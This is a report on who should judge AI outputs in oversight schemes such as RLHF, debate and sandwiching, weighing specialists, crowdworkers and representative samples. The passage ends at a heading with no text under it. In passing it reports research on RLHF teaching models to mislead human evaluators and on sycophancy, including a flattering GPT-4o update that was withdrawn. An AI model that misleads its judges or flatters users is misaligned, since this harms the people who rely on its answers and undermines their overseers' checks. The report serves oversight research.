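# Who should judge in AI oversight: specialists, lay people or the public

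## What do people do in AI oversight schemes, and who could do it?

AI oversight is the work of checking what AI systems produce, both during training and after release. Some of this work needs no people. For example, a program can check whether a system has won a game of Go. Most useful work has no such test, so developers rely on people to judge which of two answers is better, which side of an argument is right, or what a system ought to refuse. In this report, a judge is anyone whose judgement an oversight scheme uses. Other terms in the literature include rater, annotator, labeller and evaluator. The pool is the set of people from whom a developer draws judges.

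Suppose a patient asks an AI system how much of a medicine they can take alongside another drug. Judging the answer involves a question of fact, whether the dose is right, and a question of value, how blunt the warning should be. A pharmacist can check the dose, but it is much less obvious that a pharmacist's preference about the warning should count for more than a patient's.

### Learning from comparisons

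The usual way to turn such judgements into behaviour is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people are predicted to prefer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version that OpenAI used to turn its language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote sample answers for GPT-3 to imitate and then ranked between four and nine outputs for the same prompt. A ranking of nine outputs provides 36 pairwise comparisons.

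From these rankings the researchers trained a reward model, a second network that gives any output a single score, *r*. They fitted it so that the gap between two scores predicts which output a person would pick:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Equal scores predict an even split, and a one-point lead for A predicts that A wins about 73% of the time. In the last step, the language model answers fresh prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a learning algorithm shifts the language model towards higher scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. No person reads the answers at this stage. The reward model stands in for the judges, so their mistakes carry over into training along with their correct judgements.

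The method worked well enough that contractors preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. But a ranking records which answer a judge preferred, not why. In the medicine case, one choice covers both the dose and the tone. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the result was aligned to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and themselves, rather than to human values in general.

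### When judges cannot tell good from bad

RLHF trains a model to produce whatever judges approve of. This works while judges can recognise a good output. A judge who does not know the right dose of a drug will tend to pick the answer that looks more careful, and training will then produce careful-looking answers. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, measured how much this problem already affects simple fact-checking. In the study, 475 people recruited through Prolific used the web to check sentences from the replies of Google's Gemini model. They were right 75.1% of the time, compared with 87.7% for an AI fact-checker.

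One reason to keep people in the process is that they can do better than the AI where it is unsure. On the 280 sentences where the AI fact-checker was least confident, a majority vote of the participants was 71.3% accurate, compared with 60.5% for the AI, and handing those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. This gain may not carry over to other tasks. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports that people were right where the AI was wrong on only 8.9% of items, and that combining the two added 0.4 percentage points. People are also needed for the value part of the medicine answer, because finding out how they want to be warned requires consulting them at some point.

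Researchers dispute whether ordinary RLHF already teaches models to fool their judges. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguished correct answers from those that human evaluators approve and those that the reward model scores highly. In one of their reading-comprehension tests, approval rose by 9.4 percentage points after RLHF while correctness barely moved. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the training set-up cut the stories so short that about 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough to answer the question. After they repaired the one setting they tested and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the human study, and they accept that optimising for human feedback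 creates an incentive to mislead. The mechanism is therefore plausible, but the original experiment is weak evidence of how large the effect is.

### Helping the judge

Scalable oversight methods are meant to let people supervise AI systems on tasks they could not evaluate reliably without help. Jain and colleagues prefer the term "amplified oversight", because "scalable" can also suggest just reviewing more items. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) lists some ordinary forms of help: careful selection and training of judges, interfaces that point reviewers to the important decisions, and structured deliberation. It argues that these will probably fall short, because human judgement has limits that no interface removes, and turns to protocols that break a hard task into pieces a person can check.

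Debate is the best-known of these protocols. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed that two AI systems each state an answer to a question and then take turns making short statements, each trying only to win, after which a human judge picks the winner. The proposal relies on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If one system calls a dose safe, the other can point out that the patient's second drug makes it unsafe, and the debate narrows to something the judge can check, perhaps a line in the medicine's leaflet. Counting prime numbers shows why a weak judge might be enough. One debater states how many primes lie below some huge number, and how many lie in each half of the range. The opponent says which half-count is false. They keep halving until they disagree about a single number, and the judge tests only that number.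 Irving and colleagues proved that, with perfect debaters and a judge limited to quick computations, debate can settle any problem in the class PSPACE, which includes perfect play in turn-limited Go. Without debate, the same judge could settle only problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to verify. They call this an analogy, and people are not quick algorithms. Evidence with human judges is still thin. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), judges' accuracy on questions about ten scientific and technological discoveries rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it.

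Iterated amplification gives the person helpers instead of advocates. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018), a person splits a hard question into easier ones, copies of the current AI system answer those, and the person combines the answers. In the medicine example, the easier questions might cover the usual maximum dose for adults, the effect of the patient's kidney trouble and any interaction between the two drugs. The AI system then learns to give the combined answer in one step, and copies of the improved system become the helpers for the next round. Christiano and colleagues tested this on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, with a hand-written program instead of a person. The system learned the problems nearly as fast as one trained on known answers. The researchers left open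 whether people can split up real questions this way.

### The jobs and the candidates

People do several different jobs in oversight schemes. In RLHF they compare outputs. In debate they read an argument and name a winner. In schemes that break tasks down, they split questions, answer or check the small ones, and combine the results. Somebody also writes the rules that all the others follow, a job that is easy to overlook. Ouyang and colleagues told their contractors to put helpfulness to the user first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, and a different order would have produced a different model. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, an AI system does much of the comparing against a written list of principles, so writing the list becomes a large part of what people contribute.

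The candidates for these jobs come from five main pools:

- Specialists are judges whom a developer chooses for recognised knowledge of the subject, such as pharmacists for the dose.
- Trained lay judges have no specialist knowledge of the subject but have had instruction or practice in judging. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors passed a screening test, went through onboarding and could put questions to the researchers in a shared chat room.
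- Crowdworkers are lay judges whom a developer recruits and pays through an online platform, like the Prolific participants in the fact-checking study.
- Users judge the systems they use. On the public site Chatbot Arena they type their own prompts, see answers from two models and vote for one.
- Representative samples are groups whose make-up researchers match to that of a wider population.

The pools of judges overlap. Ouyang and colleagues found their contractors through the platforms Upwork and Scale AI, so the contractors were both crowdworkers and trained lay judges. An expert in one field is also a lay judge in others, as a pharmacist is of a tax return. The right pool depends on whether judges are there to apply the developer's rules, report facts or decide on the public's behalf.

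### How good, and how many?

In debate, a slightly worse judge might lead to much worse results. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, conjectured that debate amplifies a judge's strengths and weaknesses. A strong judge can follow an argument they could never have invented and will drop a bias once a debater exposes it, so debate helps them reach answers they couldn't reach alone. A weak judge welcomes arguments that reinforce their bias, and a system trained to win will supply them. If this is right, debate helps judges above some threshold of ability and fails below it. For example, a judge might believe that anything sold without a prescription is harmless. If they are above the threshold, the debater who gives the correct dose will change their mind, but if they are below it, the other debater will win by building its case on that belief.

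Irving and Askell called the threshold "only intuition". The zone between success and failure could be very wide, or the threshold could vary so much between questions that even strong judges fall short on many. They did not claim to know which side of it most people are on, but they hoped researchers could find or train "superjudges", similar to the amateur "superforecasters" who predicted world events better than many professionals. Testing whether this is possible requires experiments with known answers, such as sandwiching, in which specialists check the work of lay people helped by AI, and consultancy, in which one adviser who may be wrong argues to the judge.

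The number of judgements needed also limits who can make them. Irving and Askell could not rule out that training a very capable system would take thousands of people, perhaps tens of thousands, answering questions or judging debates millions or even tens of millions of times. They reasoned that more judgements mean less noise, and that a developer who does not know how many are enough will want a lot. Jain and colleagues' participants managed about 25 ratings an hour. At that pace, ten million judgements would take roughly 400,000 hours, or 200 people working full time for a year. Debates take longer to judge. Irving and Askell wanted judges of their own trial transcripts to take no more than 15 to 20 minutes, and at 15 minutes each, ten million verdicts would occupy about 1,250 people for a year. A rich company could pay for that, but it would find it much harder to recruit enough pharmacists,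 tax lawyers, structural engineers and members of every other profession whose work the system touches. Specialists could make all the judgements if oversight needs only a few thousand, but if it needs tens of millions, most will have to come from other people or from a model that imitates the judges.

The number needed may turn out lower than Irving and Askell feared. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, another Google DeepMind study, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) used fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match the results of ordinary RLHF with 200,000, partly by choosing pairs of answers for which the reward model's predictions were uncertain. But their comparisons came from a simulator, a large reward model that imitates human choices, and choices from a pool of real people may be messier. Needing fewer judgements would make specialists more affordable, but each mistaken judgement would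 matter more.

### Three ways for a broad pool to go wrong

Opening the job to many people brings risks, including inconsistency, which means that different judges, or the same judge at different times, answer the same question differently. Ouyang and colleagues' trained contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, compared with about 50% if they had chosen between two outputs at random. Not all such disagreement is error. If two judges differ on the dose, at least one is mistaken, but if they differ on how blunt the warning should be, both may be reporting their preferences accurately.

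Manipulation is deliberate or trained influence that changes judgements for reasons unrelated to their merits. Flattery is a familiar example. According to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), an earlier analysis of Anthropic's preference data found that evaluators were more likely to prefer responses that matched a user's beliefs, and OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 because it had become too flattering. Training can produce flattery without anyone intending it. If judges favour agreeable answers, an AI system trained on their judgements will eventually agree with a patient who already thinks a double dose is fine.

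Contamination occurs when the data include judgements that do not come from the intended people or do not reflect their considered view, as when a crowdworker clicks at random to finish sooner. It can be hard to detect. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained reward models on comparisons after reversing a known share of them at random. With 10% reversed, accuracy on the usual check fell by only 0.9 percentage points, which few developers would investigate. Yet the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers, the signal that training relies on, halved when about a sixth of the labels were wrong for a small model and about a third for a larger one. When Wu instead reversed the closest calls, at a rate of 30%, the signal almost disappeared.

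## Should judges apply the developer's rules, report facts or decide for the public?

Wu could count the wrong labels because the experiment had reversed them. With real judges, there is often no known right answer to compare their labels with. If a judge prefers a blunt warning about a medicine and the developer prefers a gentle one, the judge has made a mistake only if the job was to answer as the developer would. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that developers rarely say which job they want judges to do, although it affects whom they should hire, what they should ask and how they should use the answers.

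### The three roles

In the first role, which Coyne calls extension, judges apply the views of the developer's staff to outputs that the staff have no time to review. If the developer thinks a judge got one wrong, it can overrule the judge, because the judge's only job was to match the developer's view.

When judges provide evidence, they tell the developer something it does not already know. This may be a fact, such as whether a dose is safe, or what a community thinks, such as whether most patients would find a warning insulting. Judges need expertise or first-hand knowledge to report facts. To learn what a community thinks, a developer can ask people who are good at judging its members' views, or poll enough ordinary members.

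Judges with authority decide for the public. Their answer gives the developer a reason to act because of who they are, even if the developer disagrees or there is no correct answer. Coyne does not think a lone crowdworker has this authority. He thinks the judges must be a random or representative sample of the population, and that the developer probably has to agree to be bound by them. He calls such a group a "mini-legislature".

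One objection is that the judges are not independent, because the developer hires them, writes the questions and counts the answers. Coyne replies that governments set up independent agencies and then do not interfere with them, and that a developer could do the same. The comparison is imperfect because a government often has to change a law in public to overrule an independent agency, while a developer can discard a batch of labels without anyone outside the company knowing.

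### What each role changes

The table gives Coyne's advice on four choices, with his sample questions adapted to the medicine answer.

| Role | Whom to select | What to ask | How to check answers | How to combine answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the developer would | "Which answer best fits company policy?" | Compare them with the developer's own labels or with other judges' answers | Usually one answer, with disagreement treated as noise |
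| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | "Given what you know, is this dose right?" | Compare them with other judges' answers | Usually one answer |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | "Would most patients find this warning too harsh?" | Avoid both comparisons | Keep the split, such as 60% to 40% |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | "Should the system be able to give this warning?" | Avoid both comparisons | By a fair rule, with majority vote as the usual starting point |

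A developer can most easily confuse the judges' roles when checking their work. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey of the method, describes two standard ways to screen labellers: how often they agree with one another and how often they agree with experts. The second screen tests knowledge if the experts are pharmacists and the question is the dose, but it tests imitation if the "expert" is a member of the developer's staff with a view about tone. Neither screen makes sense when judges express community views or have authority to decide, because the developer wants to hear their disagreement. The developer can then check little except whether the judges read the answers and whether the sample matches the population.

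Combining answers is hardest under authority, because reasonable counting rules can pick different winners. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, give an example with 23 voters and three options. Here it is with three versions of the medicine warning as the options:

| Number of patients | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
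|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Blunt | Technical | Gentle |
| 4 | Blunt | Gentle | Technical |
| 9 | Technical | Gentle | Blunt |
| 4 | Gentle | Blunt | Technical |
| 2 | Gentle | Technical | Blunt |

With two points for a first choice and one for a second, the gentle warning wins with 25 points, ahead of the technical one with 24 and the blunt one with 20. Under instant runoff, the gentle warning drops out because it has the fewest first choices, and the blunt one then beats the technical one 12 to 11. No warning wins both of its head-to-head votes, because blunt beats technical 12 to 11, technical beats gentle 13 to 10, and gentle beats blunt 15 to 8. The ranked pairs method discards the narrowest of these results, so the technical warning wins.

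Whoever picks the rule can therefore pick the warning, even if the public casts all the votes. Ordinary RLHF hides this choice. Conitzer and colleagues point out that fitting one reward model to many people's comparisons already combines their preferences, though not transparently.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic chose their judges

Coyne reads OpenAI's work on InstructGPT as extension. Ouyang and colleagues scored applicants on four things:

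- how often they agreed with the researchers about which texts were sensitive
- how often they agreed with the researchers' rankings of outputs
- how well they wrote replies to delicate prompts, as rated by the researchers from 1 to 7
- the topics and cultural groups for which they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech.

The researchers used soft cut-offs of 75% agreement for the first two and a score of 6 for the third. Coyne also quotes them as saying "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study".

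The original paper is a less clear case of extension, because that statement describes only one of the four influences Ouyang and colleagues list. The others are the labellers' own preferences, the customers whose prompts the researchers used, and the waitlist from which OpenAI picked those customers. The waitlist began with OpenAI's own employees. The researchers also wanted labellers who were "sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups", an aim closer to gathering evidence about communities.

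Coyne treats the question about cultural groups as a minor inconsistency, but his own account suggests that it need not be one. He allows that a developer may want to track something outside itself, such as a community's standards, and in that case it should choose judges who are good at tracking it. However, OpenAI tested this ability mostly by checking whether applicants agreed with its researchers.

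It is hard to tell how much the screening mattered. Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group from the same vendors without screening them. These labellers agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the screened group, and they preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often. The screened labellers were clearly not an unusually uniform group, but this does not show that the screening failed, because labellers who agree with one another may not agree with OpenAI.

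Coyne reads Anthropic's early work as evidence. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, mostly let crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant and did not filter them by agreement. They hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would give as much benefit for the effort as a smaller dataset with more checking.

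When the researchers selected crowdworkers, about 20 workers based in the United States had produced about 80% of the data. The researchers chose those whose conversations with the AI were sophisticated and varied, because they conjectured that people who write well also judge well. When labels were later compared on about 320 examples, researchers and crowdworkers agreed only about 63% of the time.

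Bai and colleagues give a more practical reason for not filtering in an appendix. They had workers review each other's conversations, but workers who raised harder topics got lower agreement scores, and the models kept changing. Workers' scores as reviewers also matched poorly with the researchers' opinion of the conversations those workers had written, which is some evidence against the idea that good writers make good judges.

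These workers were also unreliable judges of fact. The researchers told them to reward honesty but did not expect them to do much fact-checking, and the workers often preferred answers with links that did not work. Coyne is right that Anthropic gave its judges more independence than OpenAI did, but their choices mostly showed what a few articulate American crowdworkers liked. No developer should rely on that to decide whether a dose is correct.

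### How mixing roles goes wrong

Coyne describes three failures, and one process can have all of them. In self-defeat, parts of the process work against each other. Suppose a developer recruits 1,000 people who match the population, and 300 of them want blunt warnings. The developer's staff prefer gentle warnings, and it then removes people who often disagree with them. If this removes 200 of the 300 and nobody else, support for blunt warnings falls from 30% to 12.5%, so the sample the developer paid for is no longer representative. Coyne finds a milder example at Anthropic, where staff discussed difficult cases with workers on Slack and so mixed their own views into the evidence. He accepts that this may have been necessary in practice.

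Fragmentation happens when the instructions don't define the judges' role. One judge follows what they take to be company policy, another reports what most people would think, and a third gives their own opinion. The reward model then learns from a mixture of all three. Coyne gives the example of OpenAI, which instructed judges to make sure outputs are "helpful, truthful, and harmless" without specifying by whose standard.

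This example is weaker than it looks. In the original, OpenAI followed that sentence with definitions of each word and rules for trading them off. The sheet was also for the final evaluations, so those answers did not train the reward model. Still, after a page of rules, OpenAI told labellers to settle borderline cases by asking which output they would rather receive themselves, which is the kind of switch that worries Coyne.

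Some evidence suggests that people given the same question answer it from different standpoints. In *Label from Somewhere*, Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) asked 30 crowdworkers to judge the fairness of short texts and note which parts of their own background had affected each judgement. The workers drew on personal experience, but they also imagined how other people would see the text, and they often said they were unsure. The study had no comparison group, and the exercise itself prompted some changes of view, so it cannot show how often this happens in ordinary labelling. Coyne suggests that fragmentation may partly explain why judges so often disagree, but he leaves it to future research to test how much instructions matter.

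Misattribution is a mismatch between what a developer says about its process and what it does. In the example above, the developer might announce that the public had chosen gentle warnings. If a patient then ignored one and took a double dose, the developer could blame the public, even though its own screening had shaped that choice. Coyne considers this failure particularly serious because it lets developers appear to hand over responsibility that they have kept.

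### Diverse pools and representative pools

Coyne calls a pool "diverse" if it contains a wide range of relevant differences and "representative" if its make-up roughly matches the population's, though people often use the words interchangeably. A representative sample of 50 people might include nobody with serious kidney disease, and so miss a danger that such a patient would notice at once. A developer could deliberately recruit several kidney patients, but the pool's average view about tone would then no longer represent the public's.

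Diversity therefore matters more when judges are looking for harms, and representativeness matters more when they are reporting a community's views or deciding for it. Conitzer and colleagues similarly argue for diverse input on questions of fact, because a diverse group is less likely to miss something important. Under extension, judges need not be diverse or representative, and Coyne expects a developer to end up with judges who resemble its staff. Arzberger and colleagues criticise labelling schemes for treating judges as interchangeable. The criticism is fair when the developer wants to know what different people think, but under extension judges are supposed to be interchangeable.

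Conitzer and colleagues start from everyone an AI system affects and suggest several ways to choose who speaks for them. A developer could sample people with the methods used to select citizens' assemblies, let the people affected elect representatives, or let them delegate their say to someone they trust. Somebody else would have to speak for small children. Coyne notes that nobody voted for the people who do this work now, so elections might give judges a stronger claim to authority.

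### Which role for which question?

Coyne recommends splitting each judgement into parts and giving each part its own process. The judges' role in each part then depends mainly on what would make an answer correct. If the answer is true or false whatever anyone believes, judges should supply evidence about the facts; he gives the example of a medication dose. If a community's beliefs set the standard, as with offensive language, judges should supply evidence about those beliefs. If reasonable people disagree and nothing settles the matter, it can be appropriate for judges either to apply the developer's rules (extension) or to decide for the public (authority).

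Coyne argues that companies have a legitimate interest in how their products talk, which favours extension for matters of style. Extension also keeps the developer responsible when something goes wrong. But it leaves power with a few people nobody chose, so he favours authority for decisions with a large effect on the public, such as how an AI system should handle political controversies.

In the medicine answer, the dose is easier to judge than the warning. The developer should hire pharmacists, ask what they know, compare their answers and settle on one dose. Any of the roles could apply to the warning. If its bluntness is only a matter of style, the developer can decide. If the aim is to avoid insulting patients, the developer should ask a representative sample of them and preserve any disagreement in their answers. If patients are entitled to decide how a machine talks to them about their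 health, they should have the final say. The wording also raises a question of fact, because one version may prevent more overdoses than another.

### Where the scheme falls short

Splitting broad questions into narrower ones helps, and developers already do this to some extent. Ouyang and colleagues stopped asking labellers whether an output was "potentially harmful", because they had to guess how people would use it. Labellers were instead asked narrower questions, such as whether the output contained violent content or gave harmful advice. Coyne cites work in which judging aspects separately gave better results than making one overall judgement.

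But some questions mix fact and value however finely a developer divides them. Whether advice is harmful depends on what it is likely to cause and how bad that would be. Even a pharmacist who calls a dose safe makes a value judgement that the remaining risk is small enough. A developer can ask pharmacists how large the risk is and patients how much risk they accept, but it cannot do this for every sentence an AI system writes. Each extra process also requires its own judgements, and Coyne accepts that at some point the added burden will outweigh the benefit.

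Someone also has to decide which role a question calls for, and Coyne's test does not always settle this. One of his examples is whether an AI system should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or refuse to answer. There is a fact about who won, yet he assigns the question to authority because refusing to answer raises questions of democratic legitimacy. This is reasonable, but it comes from a political judgement, and a company that wanted to keep control could just as easily call the question a matter of style. Coyne's arguments from property, responsibility and democracy support different conclusions, and he does not rank them. In practice, the developer will use its own authority to decide whether the public has authority over a question.

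Separate processes can also conflict. Pharmacists may prefer a warning that lists every exception, while patients prefer one they can read in ten seconds. Bai and colleagues found this kind of conflict when they collected judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness separately. Reward models trained mainly on one set of judgements did much worse than chance at predicting the other. Training on both solved much of the problem, but the researchers still had to choose the balance. Depending on their choice, the AI system avoided sensitive topics or engaged with nearly all of them.

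Coyne replies that any method that produces a single score already weighs values against each other, so separate processes only make the problem visible. He is right, and this is an advantage, because outsiders can criticise weights they can see. He also replies that developers can ask the same question about the weights, namely whether judges should extend the developer's view, supply evidence or decide. But then someone has to choose the judges' role for that question too, and the scheme doesn't specify who.

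OpenAI's researchers decided how judges should weigh helpfulness against truthfulness and harmlessness in InstructGPT's final evaluations. Their instructions let a much more helpful answer beat one that was slightly more truthful or harmless, except in high-stakes fields such as medical advice. For the medicine answer, that exception would put the right dose ahead of a friendly tone. Many patients would probably agree with the exception, although they didn't write it.

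## How can researchers find out who judges well?

Experiments on judging mostly use questions of fact, such as whether a dose is right, because researchers can score the answers. But developers most need human judges for questions whose answers nobody can look up. Irving and Askell explain in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that developers with a reliable source of answers would train the AI system on it directly, but without one they cannot tell whether the judges were right. They suggest starting with questions where the experimenters know the answer and the judge does not. Researchers then have to assume that people who do well on these questions will also do well on questions nobody can answer. They can test part of this assumption, for example by checking whether someone who judges medical debates well also judges tax debates well. Irving and Askell note that expertise often fails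 to carry over between fields, but they think skill at weighing arguments might.

### People in place of AI debaters

In 2019 AI systems could not debate in ordinary language, so Irving and Askell proposed experiments with people in every role. Two people debate, one honestly and one lying, and a third decides who is telling the truth. A good task for such an experiment meets several conditions:

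- The experimenters know the true answer.
- The false answer is plausible, and the judge does not know the true one in advance.
- The debaters know more than the judge.
- Neither debater can prove their whole case within the length limit.
- The judge can check some facts.
- Nothing apart from the arguments, such as tone of voice, gives the liar away.

Their simplest task uses a photograph of a cat or a dog that only the debaters can see. The debaters argue over which animal it shows by drawing rectangles on it, and at the end each may show the judge a single pixel. The honest debater won most informal games by pinning the liar down to smaller and smaller areas. But a judge could spoil the game by giving each debater 15 seconds to name as many details as possible, because people find it hard to invent details quickly and an AI system might not.

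They also tried debates between experts in front of lay people. In one, about theoretical computer science, even the lay person in the room believed the dishonest debater, because that person had misunderstood the question and the honest debater never found out. In a second debate, the judge could ask questions throughout, and everyone who judged it picked the honest side. Two informal trials are weak evidence, but a researcher who had run only the first might have blamed the judge for a fault in the format.

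AI systems can now play the debaters, but debaters who lie poorly are still a problem. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, a Google DeepMind study of large language models (LLMs), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) point out that developers had trained the models used as debaters to be honest, which may have handicapped whichever one had to defend the wrong answer. A judge who does well against such a debater may do much worse against a system that has learned to win.

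### Sandwiching

Ajeya Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, proposed testing an AI system with two groups of people, one that knows less than the system and one that knows more. In medicine, for example, the system might know more about drug interactions than most patients but less than pharmacists. Patients judge its answers with whatever help the researchers want to test, and the researchers then check how closely the patients' judgements match the pharmacists'. Cotra agreed with a reader that the specialists should stay out of the training process entirely. Otherwise researchers couldn't tell whether success came from the help or from the specialists' knowledge.

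The design also measures the gap in accuracy between the two pools and how much of it the help closes. If patients are right 60% of the time alone and 80% with help, and pharmacists are right 90% of the time, the help has closed two thirds of the 30-point gap.

One weakness is that the design treats the specialists' answers as correct. If the pharmacists all learned the same outdated limit for a drug, a patient who gets the dose right would be marked wrong. The design also requires people who know more than the AI system, and they will become harder to find as systems improve. Cotra replies that methods which let several kinds of lay people match specialists in several fields would probably keep working once a system is slightly better than the best specialists. That is reasonable, but no sandwiching experiment can check it. Another reader of her post was less hopeful and compared the problem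 to that of a business owner who hires a lawyer to draft a contract. People have had centuries to work on that problem, and the reader would still expect an owner who knows the law to get a better contract.

### Hiding information from the judge

Because specialists are expensive, many researchers create a knowledge gap by asking about an article that the debaters can read and the judge cannot. The debaters quote from it, and software confirms that the quotations are real. Researchers use the article to determine the correct answers, and they compare debate with how well judges do without any help and how well they do when they can read the article. Kenton and colleagues, who used language models as judges, found that debate usually produced results between the two.

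Judges in these experiments have not seen a relevant passage, which is an unusual kind of ignorance. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that debate can help in these experiments by revealing the missing passage, and that its advantage over a single adviser was smaller in mathematics, coding and logic. The design is also a poor way to compare specialists with lay people. A pharmacist who has not seen the article starts with as little as anyone else, so the experiment removes the advantage that a developer would pay a specialist for.

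*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* handles prior knowledge differently. The researchers picked subjects that few people know about, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules), and asked each person for an answer before and after the debate. This let them separate what the debate added from what people already believed. The same method would work for pharmacists.

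### What should a scheme have to beat?

A judge's accuracy is hard to interpret without a baseline. The usual baseline is consultancy, in which one adviser argues for an answer and the judge asks questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that anyone deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer is in much the same position as this judge. In ordinary consultancy, researchers make the adviser argue for the wrong answer half the time, while in open consultancy it argues for its own best answer. Kenton and colleagues' adviser, Google's Gemini Pro 1.5, chose correctly on 88% of questions about articles hidden from the judge, 84% of text questions with nothing hidden and 71% of questions with images.

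A judge who believes everything the consultant says scores 50% in ordinary consultancy but 84% on the text questions in open consultancy.

Data from Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, show how a scheme can beat one and lose to the other. They asked 68 people to judge claims about COVID-19. Accuracy was 70% after a debate and 60% after ordinary consultancy, a clear win for debate. But their breakdown of the consultancy sessions implies that people were right 84% of the time when the adviser was right and 37% when it was wrong. Those two rates give a rough estimate of what would have happened with a better adviser:

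| How often the adviser is right | Judges with one adviser | Believing the adviser every time | Judges after a debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 61% | 50% | 70% |
| 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 84% | 76% | 84% | 70% |

Debate does worse than a single adviser once that adviser is right more than about 70% of the time, and from that point people would do even better by always accepting the adviser's answer. The estimate in the last row probably overstates the judges' accuracy a little, because an adviser that picks its own answer tends to go wrong on the hardest questions, and Kenton and colleagues found that judges caught fewer of those mistakes than of wrong answers the adviser had been assigned to defend.

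*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) argues that an oversight scheme should have to do better than simple deference to the AI system. It also reanalyses an earlier experiment in which people working with a chatbot had beaten both the chatbot and people working alone. On factual questions, participants who went beyond a single exchange with the chatbot were less likely to be right. Some of the original gain may therefore have come from participants answering when they knew the answer and believing the chatbot when they didn't. Someone who does this gets a high score but never catches a mistake outside their own knowledge, and catching such mistakes is the purpose of oversight.

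Comparing debate with double consultancy also helps explain why debate works when it does. In double consultancy, as described in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two advisers write their arguments separately and the judge reads both. If debate beats ordinary consultancy but not double consultancy, the judge probably benefited from hearing the other side and gained little from the rebuttals.

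### Measuring whether honesty pays

Blind trust can produce high accuracy, so accuracy cannot be the whole test. Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, propose measuring how much better an AI system does with a judge when it argues for the truth. Their agent score difference is

$$\text{ASD} = \log p_{\text{true}} - \log p_{\text{false}}$$

where the first probability is the judge's belief in the system's answer when it argues for the true one, and the second is the judge's belief when it argues for the false one. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference is about 0.29. A judge who believes everything gives 1 both times, so the difference is zero however accurate the system happens to be. The measure does not depend on how often the adviser is right, so researchers no longer have to choose between ordinary and open consultancy.

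Sudhir and colleagues tested the measure on 100 primary-school mathematics problems, with a small model, GPT-4o-mini, as the judge. On a version of the score with a maximum of 2, debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42, the judge working alone scored 1.24, and consultancy scored less than 0.4. The experiment was small, and the models lied only because the researchers told them to. Still, the measure would suit a comparison of human pools, because it distinguishes people who can tell truth from lies and people who happened to get an honest adviser.

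### Language models in place of human judges

Kenton and colleagues' experiments took about five million calls to language models and no human judges. Sessions with people in Rahman and colleagues' study lasted about 11 minutes each, so few researchers could afford to run anything similar with people. Models are useful for trying many versions of a scheme and dropping the ones that make no difference. For example, cutting debates from three rounds to one had no significant effect.

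AI judges' results are a poor guide to how people will do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, debate helped the human judges, but its effect on models varied. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be chance. These models already knew most of the answers and the people did not, so the models were hardly in a lay judge's position.

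Researchers can try to make models imitate human judges more closely. Rahman and colleagues gave models the backgrounds and beliefs of different kinds of people, and these models were right 78.5% of the time after a debate, compared with 70.1% for the human judges and 69.8% for models without a background. They present this as a reason to consider such models as supervisors, and it may be one. But the models failed as stand-ins for people, because an accurate imitation of judges who are wrong about 30% of the time should be wrong equally often.

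Models also have quirks. Kenton and colleagues suspect that their Gemini judges marked down debaters that used a rival company's model. A thousand verdicts from one model are more like one person answering a thousand times than like a thousand people answering once, so researchers can learn almost nothing from them about how much the judges in a pool differ.

### Agreement is not accuracy

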